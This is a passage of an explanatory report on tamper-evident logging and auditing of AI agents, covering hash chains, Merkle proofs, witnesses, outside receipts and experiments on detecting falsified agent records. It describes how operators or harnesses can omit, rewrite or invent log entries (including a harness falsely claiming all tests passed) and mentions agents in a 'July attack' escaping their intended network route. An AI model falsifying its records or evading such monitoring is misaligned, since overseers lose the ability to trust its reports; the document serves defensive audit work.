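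The other gap affects a reader who asks the trusted machine to check only the last tag. An intruder can change entry 300, recompute the hash chain from there and use the current key to make a valid last tag. The old tags no longer match, but nobody finds out until the trusted machine receives the log and checks each one. To fix this, Ma and Tsudik combine each new signature into a single running signature for the whole log and keep only that. An intruder cannot remove the last twenty entries' signatures from it, so a shortened log fails the check. The intruder could still discard the entire log and start another, but a reader would notice if someone else had recorded the start of the original.

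All of these designs rely on the machine to erase its old keys. An operator that kept a copy of A₀ can compute every later key, remake every tag and rewrite the log from the first entry, and outsiders can't check whether a copy exists. In Schneier and Kelsey's terms, the operator is an intruder who took control before the first entry, so the method has no earlier entries to protect. Some of their examples involve an owner who might cheat, but in the main one the log sits in an electronic wallet with secrets sealed inside it. Special hardware can protect an AI system's keys in a similar way, but it has its own weaknesses.

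Anyone who can check the tags has the secret key A₀, and so could have forged them. If a regulator held the key, the tags would not settle a dispute between the regulator and the operator. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates writing a log from verifying it, so members of the public can check the log without being able to forge it. This protects the operator from a dishonest reader, but an operator that kept its first secret key could still forge the log.

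One suggestion in the earlier paper, by Schneier and Kelsey, does constrain an operator. Two logging machines would periodically exchange their current hashes, and each would record the other's hash in its own log. If one machine belongs to the operator and the other to a customer, the customer's log then contains a checkpoint of the operator's log.

### Short proofs for long logs

An outsider who holds a checkpoint may want to verify a single entry without reading the whole log. A hash chain is inefficient for this because the operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach estimate that these hashes total about 800 megabytes for an entry picked at random from a log of 80 million, compared with about 3 kilobytes of data in their own design.

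It uses a *Merkle tree*, in which the program hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and so on until one hash, the *root*, remains. For the four entries of run 212, the program first computes a hash of each entry, a₁ to a₄. It then computes

b₁ = H(a₁, a₂) and b₂ = H(a₃, a₄)

and finally the root, r₄ = H(b₁, b₂). The operator signs the root and sends it out as the checkpoint.

To prove that the log contains e₃, the operator supplies e₃, a₄ and b₁. The reader hashes e₃ to get a₃, combines it with a₄ to get b₂, combines b₁ with b₂, and compares the result with the root. This is an *inclusion proof*. The *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), explains that such a proof shows that an entry is in a log. A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log only extends an older one.

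Suppose the log grows to eight entries. The new root is r₈ = H(r₄, c), where c is the top hash for entries five to eight. A reader who kept r₄ needs only c to check that the new tree still contains the old one. If the operator had removed e₃, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not find a value of c for which H(r₄, c) matched the new root. Logs whose size is not a power of two need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

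The number of hashes in a proof grows slowly with the size of the log because each level of the tree halves the number of branches. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, an inclusion proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A hash chain would need half a million hashes on average to prove the same thing, or 16 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach calculate that a consistency proof needs at most twice as many hashes as the tree has levels, so at most about 40 here.

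Their paper, written with banks and system administrators in mind, also describes a feature that seems well suited to counting unsafe actions. Each entry can carry a mark such as "important", and each higher point of the tree carries the mark if anything below it does. The hashes cover the marks, so the operator can hand over all the marked entries with a proof that the list is complete, and the reader can skip every branch without a mark. If the mark were "unsafe", an operator that published a count of one could prove that its log contained exactly one entry with that label. A reader would still have to sample unmarked branches, in case the operator had failed to pass a mark up the tree. The proof also doesn't show whether the labels are right, so the mislabelled email from the earlier example would still be missing from the count.

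The same marks can show which entries an operator may delete. A regulator could agree to let the operator delete routine entries after six months, and the operator could then prove that it had deleted nothing else.

These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that an operator can falsify everything a checkpoint covers if it knows that nobody will check that checkpoint. Checking a small share of the checkpoints can still expose widespread falsification. A reader who tests a random tenth of them has a 90% chance of missing a single falsified checkpoint, but if the operator falsifies thirty, the chance of missing them all is only about 4%.

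### When readers see different logs

The best-known system of this kind protects websites. A secure site identifies itself with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. An authority might mistakenly issue a certificate to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency* puts certificates into public, append-only *transparency logs*, whose keepers must be able to prove that they have not removed or changed anything. A site's real owner can search these logs for certificates it never requested. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that the system uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach described.

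A log's keeper answers each submission with a signed timestamp. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a late draft of the standard, anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and a keeper that cannot give one has produced evidence against itself. A similar reply for agent logs would show who is at fault when an entry is missing. If the operator has the keeper's timestamp for the entry, the keeper lost it. If the operator has no timestamp, it probably never sent the entry.

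Logging is easier to enforce for certificates than for agent actions. A browser can refuse a certificate that comes without a log's timestamp, so an impostor gains little by staying out of the logs. An agent's email, however, reaches its recipient whether or not anyone has logged it.

A dishonest keeper could maintain two trees. Suppose the operator keeps its own log and the stranger has complained about the contract. The operator shows the stranger a log that includes the email and shows the regulator one that omits it. Both logs pass their inclusion and consistency proofs, because each reader has only the checkpoints from the version they were shown. An early draft of the certificate standard, the IETF's *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, notes that comparing roots reveals the trick, but the stranger and the regulator would first have to find each other. Crosby and Wallach suggest that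 readers automatically pass checkpoints to one another, or that the keeper publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Their scheme needs at least one honest auditor to receive the checkpoints.

*Witnesses* make the comparison routine. A witness is an organisation that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the keeper presents a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and signs the new one only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. Witnesses never need to see the log entries, so the operator's confidential data stays with the operator.

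The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, two conflicting histories of the same length need 2q signatures between them, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, a single dishonest witness could be enough to support both histories. Requiring four signatures raises that to three dishonest witnesses, but two witnesses going offline would then hold up every checkpoint. The calculation also assumes that the witnesses are independent, so five subsidiaries of the operator would count as one witness.

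### Proving when an entry was written

An operator may want to backdate an entry. In the email example, it could write an approval today and date it last week, which would make an unsafe action look permitted. A timestamping service prevents this by signing a hash of the entry together with the time the hash arrived. The operator can get a timestamp for the new approval, but the timestamp will show today's date.

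Such a timestamp proves that the entry existed by a certain time, but not how much earlier the operator wrote it. An operator could prepare a whole chain in advance and submit it piece by piece, so that an invented test run seemed to happen over an afternoon. Copying the service's latest reply into the next entry proves that the entry was written after the reply, because the operator cannot predict the reply's signature. Each entry then has an earliest and a latest possible time, and the interval between them depends on how often the operator contacts the service.

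### Designs for AI agents

Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python, combines most of these parts. Each entry has eight fields, including the action the model proposed, the guardrails' verdicts, any human approval, the command that ran and what it changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues left out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

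The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, typically of 100 entries. It then combines the root of each tree with the result for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root for batch t. Each result Rₜ depends on the one before, so a missing batch leaves a gap. The recorder publishes each 32-byte Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company is meant to control. Everyone can read the same ledger, so it does much of what witnesses would do.

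This adds little overhead. With every protection on, the recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, so the protections added about 27. (The paper's abstract gives 48 as the added time, but that is the total.) Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Most of the workload was synthetic, but in five real coding runs with 38 events in all, the extra time was only about 14 microseconds, far less than even a fast tool call takes.

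Publishing costs depend on the ledger and on how often the operator publishes. At one publication per 100 events, 100,000 events would cost 6,885 dollars on the main Ethereum blockchain and 2.30 dollars on a cheaper network built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated these prices from measurements on a test network and assumed fees, so actual costs could differ considerably. If the agent produces one event a second, publishing every 100 events leaves the operator 100 seconds to rewrite the latest entries. Publishing every ten events shortens this to ten seconds and raises the cost on the cheaper network to 22.95 dollars.

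The complete system caught every simulated edit, deletion, reordering and fork (a second, conflicting version of the log). These results are better evidence of the code's quality than of its resistance to an operator. The hash chain alone caught 90% of the edits, but it could not have caught them if the simulated attacker had recomputed the later hashes. The forks were closer to what a key holder would do, and the system caught none of them without publication.

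A ledger still requires some trust. A reader has to know which identity on the ledger belongs to the operator, because an operator with two identities can publish two histories. An operator can also delay publication, and only someone who watches the ledger will notice. The ledger doesn't hold the log's entries, so if the operator loses or withholds them, the reader can prove only that a log existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on one beforehand. Most operators and their regulators are probably in that position, since they can agree on a log keeper in a contract or a rule.

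Two other designs are Internet-Drafts, works in progress that people submit to the IETF for discussion. Internet-Drafts expire within six months, and neither design is a standard.

Sharif's draft, dated August 2026 and expiring in February 2027, makes the hash chain mandatory but leaves signatures and outside timestamps optional. An operator could therefore follow the format fully and still produce a log that anyone with access to the file could rebuild. The draft recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate append-only system. It also includes a useful field that shows whether the harness wrote an entry before or after the action. In high-risk systems, the harness must write an entry before any action that changes something outside, so a crash during the action still leaves a record. But whoever writes the log fills in this field, so confirming it requires an outside timestamp.

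Each session in this format starts a new chain with an empty previous hash, so an operator can delete a whole session without breaking any chain. The deletion is easy to hide unless something else numbers the sessions. The draft also recommends that, at higher levels of trust, a component other than the agent write the log, on the grounds that such a component has no incentive to alter it. This is a sensible defence against the agent, but it does not help against the operator, which will often run that component as well.

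The rules for deletion are the draft's weakest part. Privacy law may require an operator to erase an entry. Under the draft, the operator replaces it with a *tombstone* containing the original entry's hash, so that readers can accept the break in the chain. Later entries depend only on that hash. The chain does not protect the rest of the tombstone, including the stated reason for the deletion, and the draft keeps the original signature without requiring a new one. Anyone who can edit the file could therefore replace the entry for the email with a tombstone citing a privacy request, and the log would still pass verification. Readers would at least see that an entry had been there, so an operator using this format ought to publish its number of tombstones next to its count of unsafe actions.

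*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a March draft that has since expired, has a more basic fault. It computes each entry's hash from seven fields, including the tool's name and the time, but not from the action's inputs or outputs. Someone could therefore change the recipient of the email from a stranger to a colleague without changing any hash. Stone nevertheless claims that a reader can detect a change to any field. The operator's public key comes in the same package as the log, and Stone concedes that nothing else authenticates it, so a forger could sign a new log with a new key. The package also includes the program that checks it, so a cautious reader would use a different program.

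### Which mechanism detects which falsification

Signatures, hash chains and outside log keepers can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness, and the chain passed verification even though it contained invented text. Signatures or outside checkpoints would not have exposed the invented text either.

The table below lists what detects each kind of falsification. The third column covers an intruder who tampers with entries written before the break-in, and the fourth covers an operator that holds every key.

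| Falsification | In the email example | Detects an intruder | Detects the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The recipient becomes a colleague | Forward-secure tags, if the hash covers the arguments | A checkpoint that an outsider received before the edit |
| Deletion | The entry for the email disappears from the middle of the log | Hash chain with forward-secure tags | An earlier outside checkpoint and a consistency proof |
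| Reordering | An approval moves ahead of the email it came after | Hash chain with forward-secure tags | An earlier outside checkpoint |
| Truncation | The log stops just before the email | A single running signature, or an outside checkpoint | An outside checkpoint that covers the missing entries |
| Backdating | An approval from today carries last week's date | Forward-secure tags, or an outside timestamp | An outside timestamp |
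| Divergent histories | The stranger sees the email in the log and the regulator does not | Comparison of checkpoints, or witnesses | Comparison of checkpoints, or witnesses |
| False writing | The entry names a colleague while the email goes to a stranger | None of these | None of these |

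## Can a log pass every check and still omit an unsafe action?

A log can pass every check and still omit an unsafe action, because signatures, hash chains and checkpoints cover only the entries that the operator chose to write. If the harness in run 212 had skipped the email to the stranger, the log would have had three entries with consecutive numbers and correct hashes. The operator could have signed it and sent the checkpoint on time, and the outsider would have kept an accurate summary of the incomplete log.

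People who design such logs know that the logs can be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which cannot reveal an event that never reached it. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework from Zhao's group, grades a log's integrity from 0 (anyone can change it unnoticed) to 3 (signed). A log could earn a 3 even if every unsafe action were missing. In its later paper, the group makes completeness a separate test and proves what an auditor can conclude without it.

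### What the operator's own log can settle

Nobody can check a claim such as "our agent is safe" against records. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

In the worked example, a company says that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, before the agent sends such an email, a signed-in person must approve a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The company's authorization server issues and logs the grants. The auditable claim is narrower than the company's because it doesn't cover an email with the contract's text pasted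 into the body.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- *Supported*: the records show that someone captured every action covered by the claim, and that each one complied.
- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes and signs its own log. The party may omit actions, but it never logs one that did not happen. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A *world* is one possible history of the period together with the records it left. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and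 "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

In one world, the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants, and the log lists both. In another, the agent also sends email c without a grant, but the operator omits c, so the log is the same. A rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". Zhao's lemma generalizes this to any two worlds that leave the same records when the claim is true in only one of them.

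Cryptography does not separate the two worlds. The final hash in each is

H(H(h₀, a), b)

and c appears nowhere in it. The operator signs the same bytes in both worlds and sends the same checkpoint. More witnesses or more frequent checkpoints would not help, because they too would cover only a and b.

The same construction works for a log of any length. For every log that shows no violations, there is a possible world in which the operator kept the same log but left out a violation by the agent. If that violation would leave every independent record the auditor reads unchanged, signatures, chains and checkpoints of the operator's own entries cannot support a claim that no violations occurred. To support that claim, the auditor needs an independent record that the violation would have changed.

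### Why one violation is enough to refute a claim

In Zhao's example, the agent sent email tx-23 to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in the chat interface, but the click does not count as approval because only the agent's own interface recorded it. The gateway logged the delivery with a matching attachment hash, but the authorization server's log contains no grant for the email. If the authorization server's log is complete for the relevant period, this one email refutes the March claim, no matter how many other records are missing.

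The claim needs evidence about every email, including any that the harness never logged. This matters for a published count of unsafe actions, because a count of one means that there was at least one and no more than one. The operator's log is decent evidence that there was at least one, since an operator has little reason to invent a violation, but it is no evidence that there were no others. Readers should therefore treat a count based only on the operator's log as a minimum.

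The rule also lets a dishonest operator that expects a verdict of "contradicted" get "undecidable" instead by losing the right log. In the example, no surviving record shows a grant for another email, tx-31, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls this email undecidable, because a grant may have existed, and reports the lost log as a separate failure. That reasoning is sound, but Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle whether an action was allowed. If the operator is the party that loses the records, it seems reasonable to make it publish the number of undecidable actions beside the number of violations.

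### Three log entries and four emails

Zhao's case of the extra email shows how much an auditor needs to reach a verdict. A valid signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account, and nobody outside the company holds a checkpoint.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict on the email is "undecidable", although it looks like a violation because the authorization server has no grant for it. The claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and the gateway's record identifies the account but not who was using it.

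If the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could tell whether the email contradicted the claim. An email from the agent would contradict it, provided the grant log is complete, but the claim doesn't cover emails from people. A matching grant would also have resolved the problem, because the email would then be consistent with the claim whoever sent it. An outside checkpoint would have helped less, because it could rule out only one explanation, that an entry was deleted. The easiest precaution is probably to give the agent an account that nobody else uses.

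Resolving the fourth email would not be enough to support the claim. The auditor would also have to match every March delivery to a grant and establish that no email could bypass the gateway. An agent might bypass it by using a personal webmail account through its browser.

### Do the model's assumptions hold?

In this example, the gateway and grant logs are independent only of the team that runs the agent. The company's IT department exports the gateway log, and its identity team exports the grant log, so a regulator who distrusts the whole company gets all three logs from the party under suspicion. The corollary then applies to the three logs together. Records from the recipient's own mail server would be better evidence.

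Records kept outside the company may also be inaccurate. *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) notes that anyone relying on a single log server must trust it to accept every valid request, keep every entry and show everyone the same log. The paper proposes that several independent organisations maintain one log together. An email missing from the gateway's log can hide a violation, and a grant missing from the authorization server's log can make a permitted email look like a violation.

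The assumption that the audited party never invents anything is already false, because agents put false output into their transcripts during the July attack. An operator might also want to write a harmless entry in place of an unsafe one, or pad the log with harmless actions that never took place. If a log had seven unsafe actions in 1,000, adding 1,000 invented harmless ones would halve the unsafe rate from 0.7% to 0.35%.

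Letting the operator invent entries does not weaken the corollary. Any given set of records is then compatible with more possible worlds, including all the earlier ones. The extra worlds can turn "supported" or "contradicted" into "undecidable", but never the reverse. But an entry that describes a violation no longer proves that one occurred, which weakens refutations based on the operator's own entries. This hardly matters if the operator wants a low violation count, but it matters more if an intruder or a tampering agent could have written the entry.

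Zhao made up the records in the example as a teaching aid and has not tested the method. Zhao proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete records and re-sign the shortened logs. Dai and colleagues ran similar experiments.

### How well readers spot a falsified record

The experiments used five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Dai and colleagues chose the harnesses from the sixteen frameworks in which they had found no record that an outsider could check. They also rated each framework on a five-step scale, placing fourteen on the lowest step and two on the next. To reach the middle step, a framework needs a second writer outside the runtime whose record is compared with the runtime's own.

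Two people rechecked a sample of the language model's other judgements from the same audit and agreed with 26 of 33, one short of the 80% standard the researchers had set in advance. The sample included no judgements about records that outsiders can check. The finding that no framework had such a record is probably right, since a second vendor's model also found none, but people checked it less than the rest of the audit.

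The next experiment tested whether a careful reader could notice a falsified record. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one message or tool result in each copy. They kept fixing their editing script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. The readers then saw one version at a time.

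| Reader | Called altered copies altered | Called clean originals altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. Claude was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, but its flags would still be of little use to an auditor who expects few altered records. If five of 100 records were altered, Claude would flag about two of those five and about five of the 95 clean ones.

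Removals were harder to spot than additions. Claude noticed 39% of the removals and 66% of the additions. The models also had trouble telling honest records from the 14 in which the harness itself had left out the model's reply. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude called 7 of those 14 unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, calling 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones unfaithful. A more capable model might catch more of the clumsy edits, but no model can catch an omission that leaves exactly the same record as an honest run, because Zhao's lemma applies to readers as well as to formal rules.

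The models' assessments of their own evidence were also inaccurate. According to Claude's output, 87% of the passages it cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, but the true figure was 69%. The gap for Gemini was 55 percentage points. An operator or regulator that uses a language model to review logs should not rely on the model's own assessment of how well its findings are supported.

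### What a second record revealed

Dai and colleagues then compared the harness's record with a ledger they kept outside it. The ledger held every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They used one check, which they call the query, to look for messages in the ledger that were missing from the record. They used the other, the reverse check, to look for material in the record that was missing from the ledger.

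| Records tested | Falsifications reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check | When the researchers fixed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness wrote falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | Not part of this test | Before some of the runs |
| Edited copies of the first set of runs | 98 of 115 | Not measured | While working on these records |
| Edited copies of runs with a DeepSeek model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, later 1 | Some exemptions came after reading the records |
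| Edited copies of runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 | Before the first run |
| The same with two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 | Before the first run |

The first row covers the 28 runs that passed the harness's own hash-chain check. In half of these runs, the invented sentence claimed that the agent had re-run the full test suite and that every test had passed.

The reverse check needs a list of exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the model. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, the check flagged 37 clean records. Most of these involved the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. The researchers had exempted that output for one harness and then extended the exemption to two more. The extension is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the records,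 so the later result of one flagged record in 115 is not a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the rules were fixed before any record existed. The checks reported 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. They raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent runs. The runs repeated the same fourteen tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. At a 3.5% rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day could have 350 false alarms a day.

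The query did flag 15 of the 84 clean records, and every finding was real. SWE-agent had refused some tool calls and failed to save them. Of the 412 calls that the model sent to that harness, 37 were missing from the record, spread over 19 runs. At its fixed thresholds, the query therefore did not flag four incomplete records.

The figure of 52 includes eight omissions in the two harnesses added later. The planned scoring script counted only three of these because it could not read the rest, and the researchers identified all eight by decoding the database export afterwards. They report this and list every prediction that failed, which makes the study easier to trust.

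### Provider copies, a lying harness and an informed attacker

An operator that controls the ledger could falsify it as well, but could not falsify the model provider's matching copies of the 708 calls. Dai and colleagues ran both checks on those copies instead of the ledger and got the same findings on all 84 runs. For the two later harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

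The researchers looked up each copy by the identifier of a call they already knew about. The match shows that nobody had changed those calls, but it doesn't rule out other calls. An auditor who suspects an operator of hiding whole runs would need the provider's own list of every call made from the operator's accounts.

A record of model traffic also fails if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in the log. The researchers built a harness that did this by replacing the output of a failed code test with a passing result before the model or the log received it. The false result therefore entered the ledger too, but so did each process's *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it finishes and that is normally zero only if it succeeded. The exit codes revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 runs without one.

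In the two runs where the agent failed to fix the fault, Claude answered correctly from the harness's record alone. When it was also given the ledger, it wrongly answered both times that the agent had succeeded. The added evidence made it more confident in the same false line, so a mechanical comparison is safer than giving a model all the evidence.

Finally, the researchers gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false material that the checks would miss. All 35 attempts that reused genuine text succeeded, while none of the 65 with newly written text did. A small repair made after this first round stopped all 50 attempts in the second, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The experiment tested only added material, so it gives no direct evidence about whether an attacker could hide an omission.

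Dai and colleagues treat the harness as the adversary and assume that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. During the GPT-5.5 runs, they kept the harness separate from the logging proxy, and no harness made a connection that bypassed it. An operator that runs both could remove that barrier. The only outside record in the study would then be the provider's copy, which covers what the model read and wrote but not what happened afterwards. For example, it would include a command that starts a script, but not the six emails the script then sends.

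The tasks were also short and involved only code. A final tool output can change without being detected by the model-traffic checks, and the exit code does not show what the output contained. The overhead was low. The logging proxy added about a millisecond to a model call, and the ledger took up 2.78 times the space of the harness's records. Most of that space went to repeated copies that a better design could avoid.

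### Commitments made before a run

An auditor cannot read an entry that nobody wrote, but can notice that it is missing if there was a reason to expect it. Suppose the operator registers 200 test runs with an outsider before the first one starts. Afterwards it reports 193 valid runs, one of which contained an unsafe action, and declares five runs invalid. Two runs are unaccounted for. If the reader believes the reports on the 193, the number of registered runs with an unsafe action is at least 1 and at most

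1 + (200 − 193) = 8

The range is wide if the operator can declare many runs invalid, so the plan should also limit exclusions. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, fixed its tasks, action budgets, validity rules and stopping rules before the first run. It allowed at most two replacement runs per experimental condition and six per block of runs. A valid run that used up its action budget counted as a failure, and the researchers could not replace it. The study also hashed its files in advance, and its software would not run if the files had changed.

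The operator also needs to commit to its test settings in advance. In *SURE-EVAL* (2026), an evaluation framework, any change to the dataset, the scoring method or certain model settings after the commitment requires a new run identity, so an operator that switched to a more lenient scorer halfway through would have two runs to explain. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which sets out what evaluators should report, recommends that they commit in advance to which results they will publish, and that they date and justify any departure from the plan.

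Researchers who preregister their plans are mostly protecting themselves from their own biases. An untrusted operator would have to give its plan to someone else before the runs, because otherwise it could write the plan after seeing the results. It could also run the tasks privately first, drop those on which the agent misbehaved and register only the rest. A separate model provider might notice the private runs, but the registration would not reveal them.

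Within a run, a gap in the entry counter also shows that an entry is missing, but the counter cannot reveal an action that never got a number. The technique is well established. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies a way to detect missing messages in syslog, a common system for sending log messages between machines.

A counter gives no warning when entries stop, since the machine may be idle or may have crashed. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) reports that earlier researchers had found every existing secure logging system vulnerable to attacks that exploit crashes. Regular "still running" messages to an outsider limit what the operator can hide. If the message at 14:05 gives a count of three entries, the operator cannot later claim that the run ended after two, but it can still hide whatever the harness recorded after the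 last message.

Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's cloud account, already works this way. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that the service delivers a signed summary of the log files every hour, even if there was no activity. Each summary refers to the one before, and CloudTrail delivers a final one when the customer stops logging. A reader can therefore distinguish an hour with no recorded activity from an hour whose summary is missing.

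In CloudTrail, AWS writes the summaries of logs that record the customer's activity. An operator that instead signs its own "still running" messages can truthfully report that it is running but falsely report no new entries while the agent is emailing the contract. A CloudTrail customer can also turn the summaries off. In AWS's example, a customer turns them off from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January, and no summary covers the log files delivered in those eight days. An auditor would see the gap but could not tell from the summaries what had happened during it. AWS also warns that its checking tool examines only log files listed in the summaries, so the check can pass without examining any other files.

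*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a stricter commitment, in which a gate writes evidence of each action to an append-only store before letting the action run. The paper concludes that the record is complete because no executed action lacks evidence. This is true of actions that go through the gate, and it is a strong defence against an agent that cannot get around it. But the agents in the July attack reached the internet by a route that OpenAI had not intended, and a gate on the approved route would not have recorded what they did there. The operator can also run another copy of the agent without the gate.

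A visible gap still needs an explanation, and many possible causes are innocent. AWS lists misconfigured storage permissions and service disruptions among the causes of missing summaries, and says that late summaries can arrive out of order and make the chain look broken temporarily. An operator and its auditor should agree beforehand how long a gap may last and what evidence would excuse it. Otherwise the operator can blame each gap on a fault, and the auditor will have no good way to reject that explanation.

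## Who can keep a record that the operator does not control?

A *second writer* is a party outside the operator's control that keeps its own record of an agent's actions. An operator can blame a gap in its own log on a fault, but a fault doesn't explain an email that the second writer recorded during the gap. Zhao recommends that every deployment name a second writer for each class of consequential action. An agent that sends emails, makes payments and edits code may need three second writers, because few outsiders see all three kinds of action.

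### Six candidates

The table below shows what six possible second writers could record if an agent emails a contract to a stranger without approval.

| Second writer | What it sees | What it misses | When it is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that receives the request, such as an outside email provider | The account, the recipient, the message and the time | Actions that never reach it, and whether a person or the agent used the account | If another company runs it |
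| Model provider | The model's request to use the email tool, and what the harness told the model afterwards | Whether the email left, what a script did later, and calls to other models | If it is not the operator |
| Network or mail gateway | Every message or connection that passes through it | Traffic by other routes, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic | If an outside firm runs it |
| Cloud host | Which machines ran, when, and which addresses they contacted | What the machines were doing | If the operator rents its machines |
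| Evaluator's test environment | Processes, file changes and requests during the test | Tests run elsewhere, and everything after release | If the evaluator, not the operator, controls the machines |
| Party harmed | The effect | Often who caused it, and any action that harmed nobody outside | Nearly always |

The receiving service is usually best placed to keep the record, because it can observe the action taking effect and identify the credentials the sender used. The model provider observes an earlier stage, so its stored copies show the model's requests, which may differ from what happened. Those copies matched the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept outside the harness. The provider's copies also cover every kind of request, including those that no outside service receives.

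The harmed party has the strongest motive to look for evidence and is the hardest for the operator to influence. But it may know only part of what happened. Hugging Face reported the July break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. Some unsafe actions also have no outside victim. If an agent deletes its own operator's data without permission, nobody outside the operator may notice.

### How a service can issue a receipt

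A log that an outside service keeps for its own purposes doesn't help a reader who can't obtain it or check who wrote it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a *receipt* for it. The paper distinguishes the agent's *owner*, on whose behalf the agent acts, from the operator that runs it. If a law firm owns the agent, a software company operates it, and a third company provides the email service, the email company would sign a receipt for each request it receives from the agent.

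1. The agent receives an authorization token, a signed pass that lets it use the email service. The token contains the law firm's public encryption key and can also list the logs where receipts should go. The token issuer's signature covers both, so the operator cannot substitute its own key without invalidating the token.
2. The agent presents the token with its request. The email service checks the issuer's signature, then sends the email or refuses.
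3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the result, the time, and whether the request succeeded, failed or was denied.
4. The service encrypts the receipt with the law firm's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
5. The service signs the encrypted receipt with its own key. It leaves a short header unencrypted, which identifies the signing key, the log and the token, the last of these by its hash.
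6. The service submits the receipt to a public transparency log whose checkpoints independent witnesses also sign. The log returns an inclusion proof.
7. The law firm later hashes the token and asks the log for every receipt with that hash. It checks each inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a signed registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The operator has no part in steps 3 to 6. Once the request has reached the service, neither the operator nor an intruder on its machines can stop or change the receipt. This is much better than a log that the harness writes.

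The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so it doesn't name the stranger. If the operator's log lists a colleague as the recipient, the law firm can hash the logged request and find that it doesn't match the receipt. But if the log has no entry for the email, the law firm learns only that the agent sent an email at 14:02. Sello lets a service add its own fields, and anyone who wants to count unsafe actions would need the recipient in one of them.

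A thief who steals a service's signing key could forge receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore dates each receipt by when the log accepted it, which the thief cannot choose. Once the registry lists the key as revoked, readers reject any receipt that the log accepted after the revocation date and keep the earlier ones, including any forgeries it accepted between the theft and that date.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that none combines the receiver's signature, encryption to the owner, a public log and retrieval by the owner. In most of them, the operator or a proxy it controls signs the record. Figuera seems harsh on Signet, giving it a "no" for receiver signatures despite reporting that its servers sign responses with their own keys.

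### When the operator is also the owner

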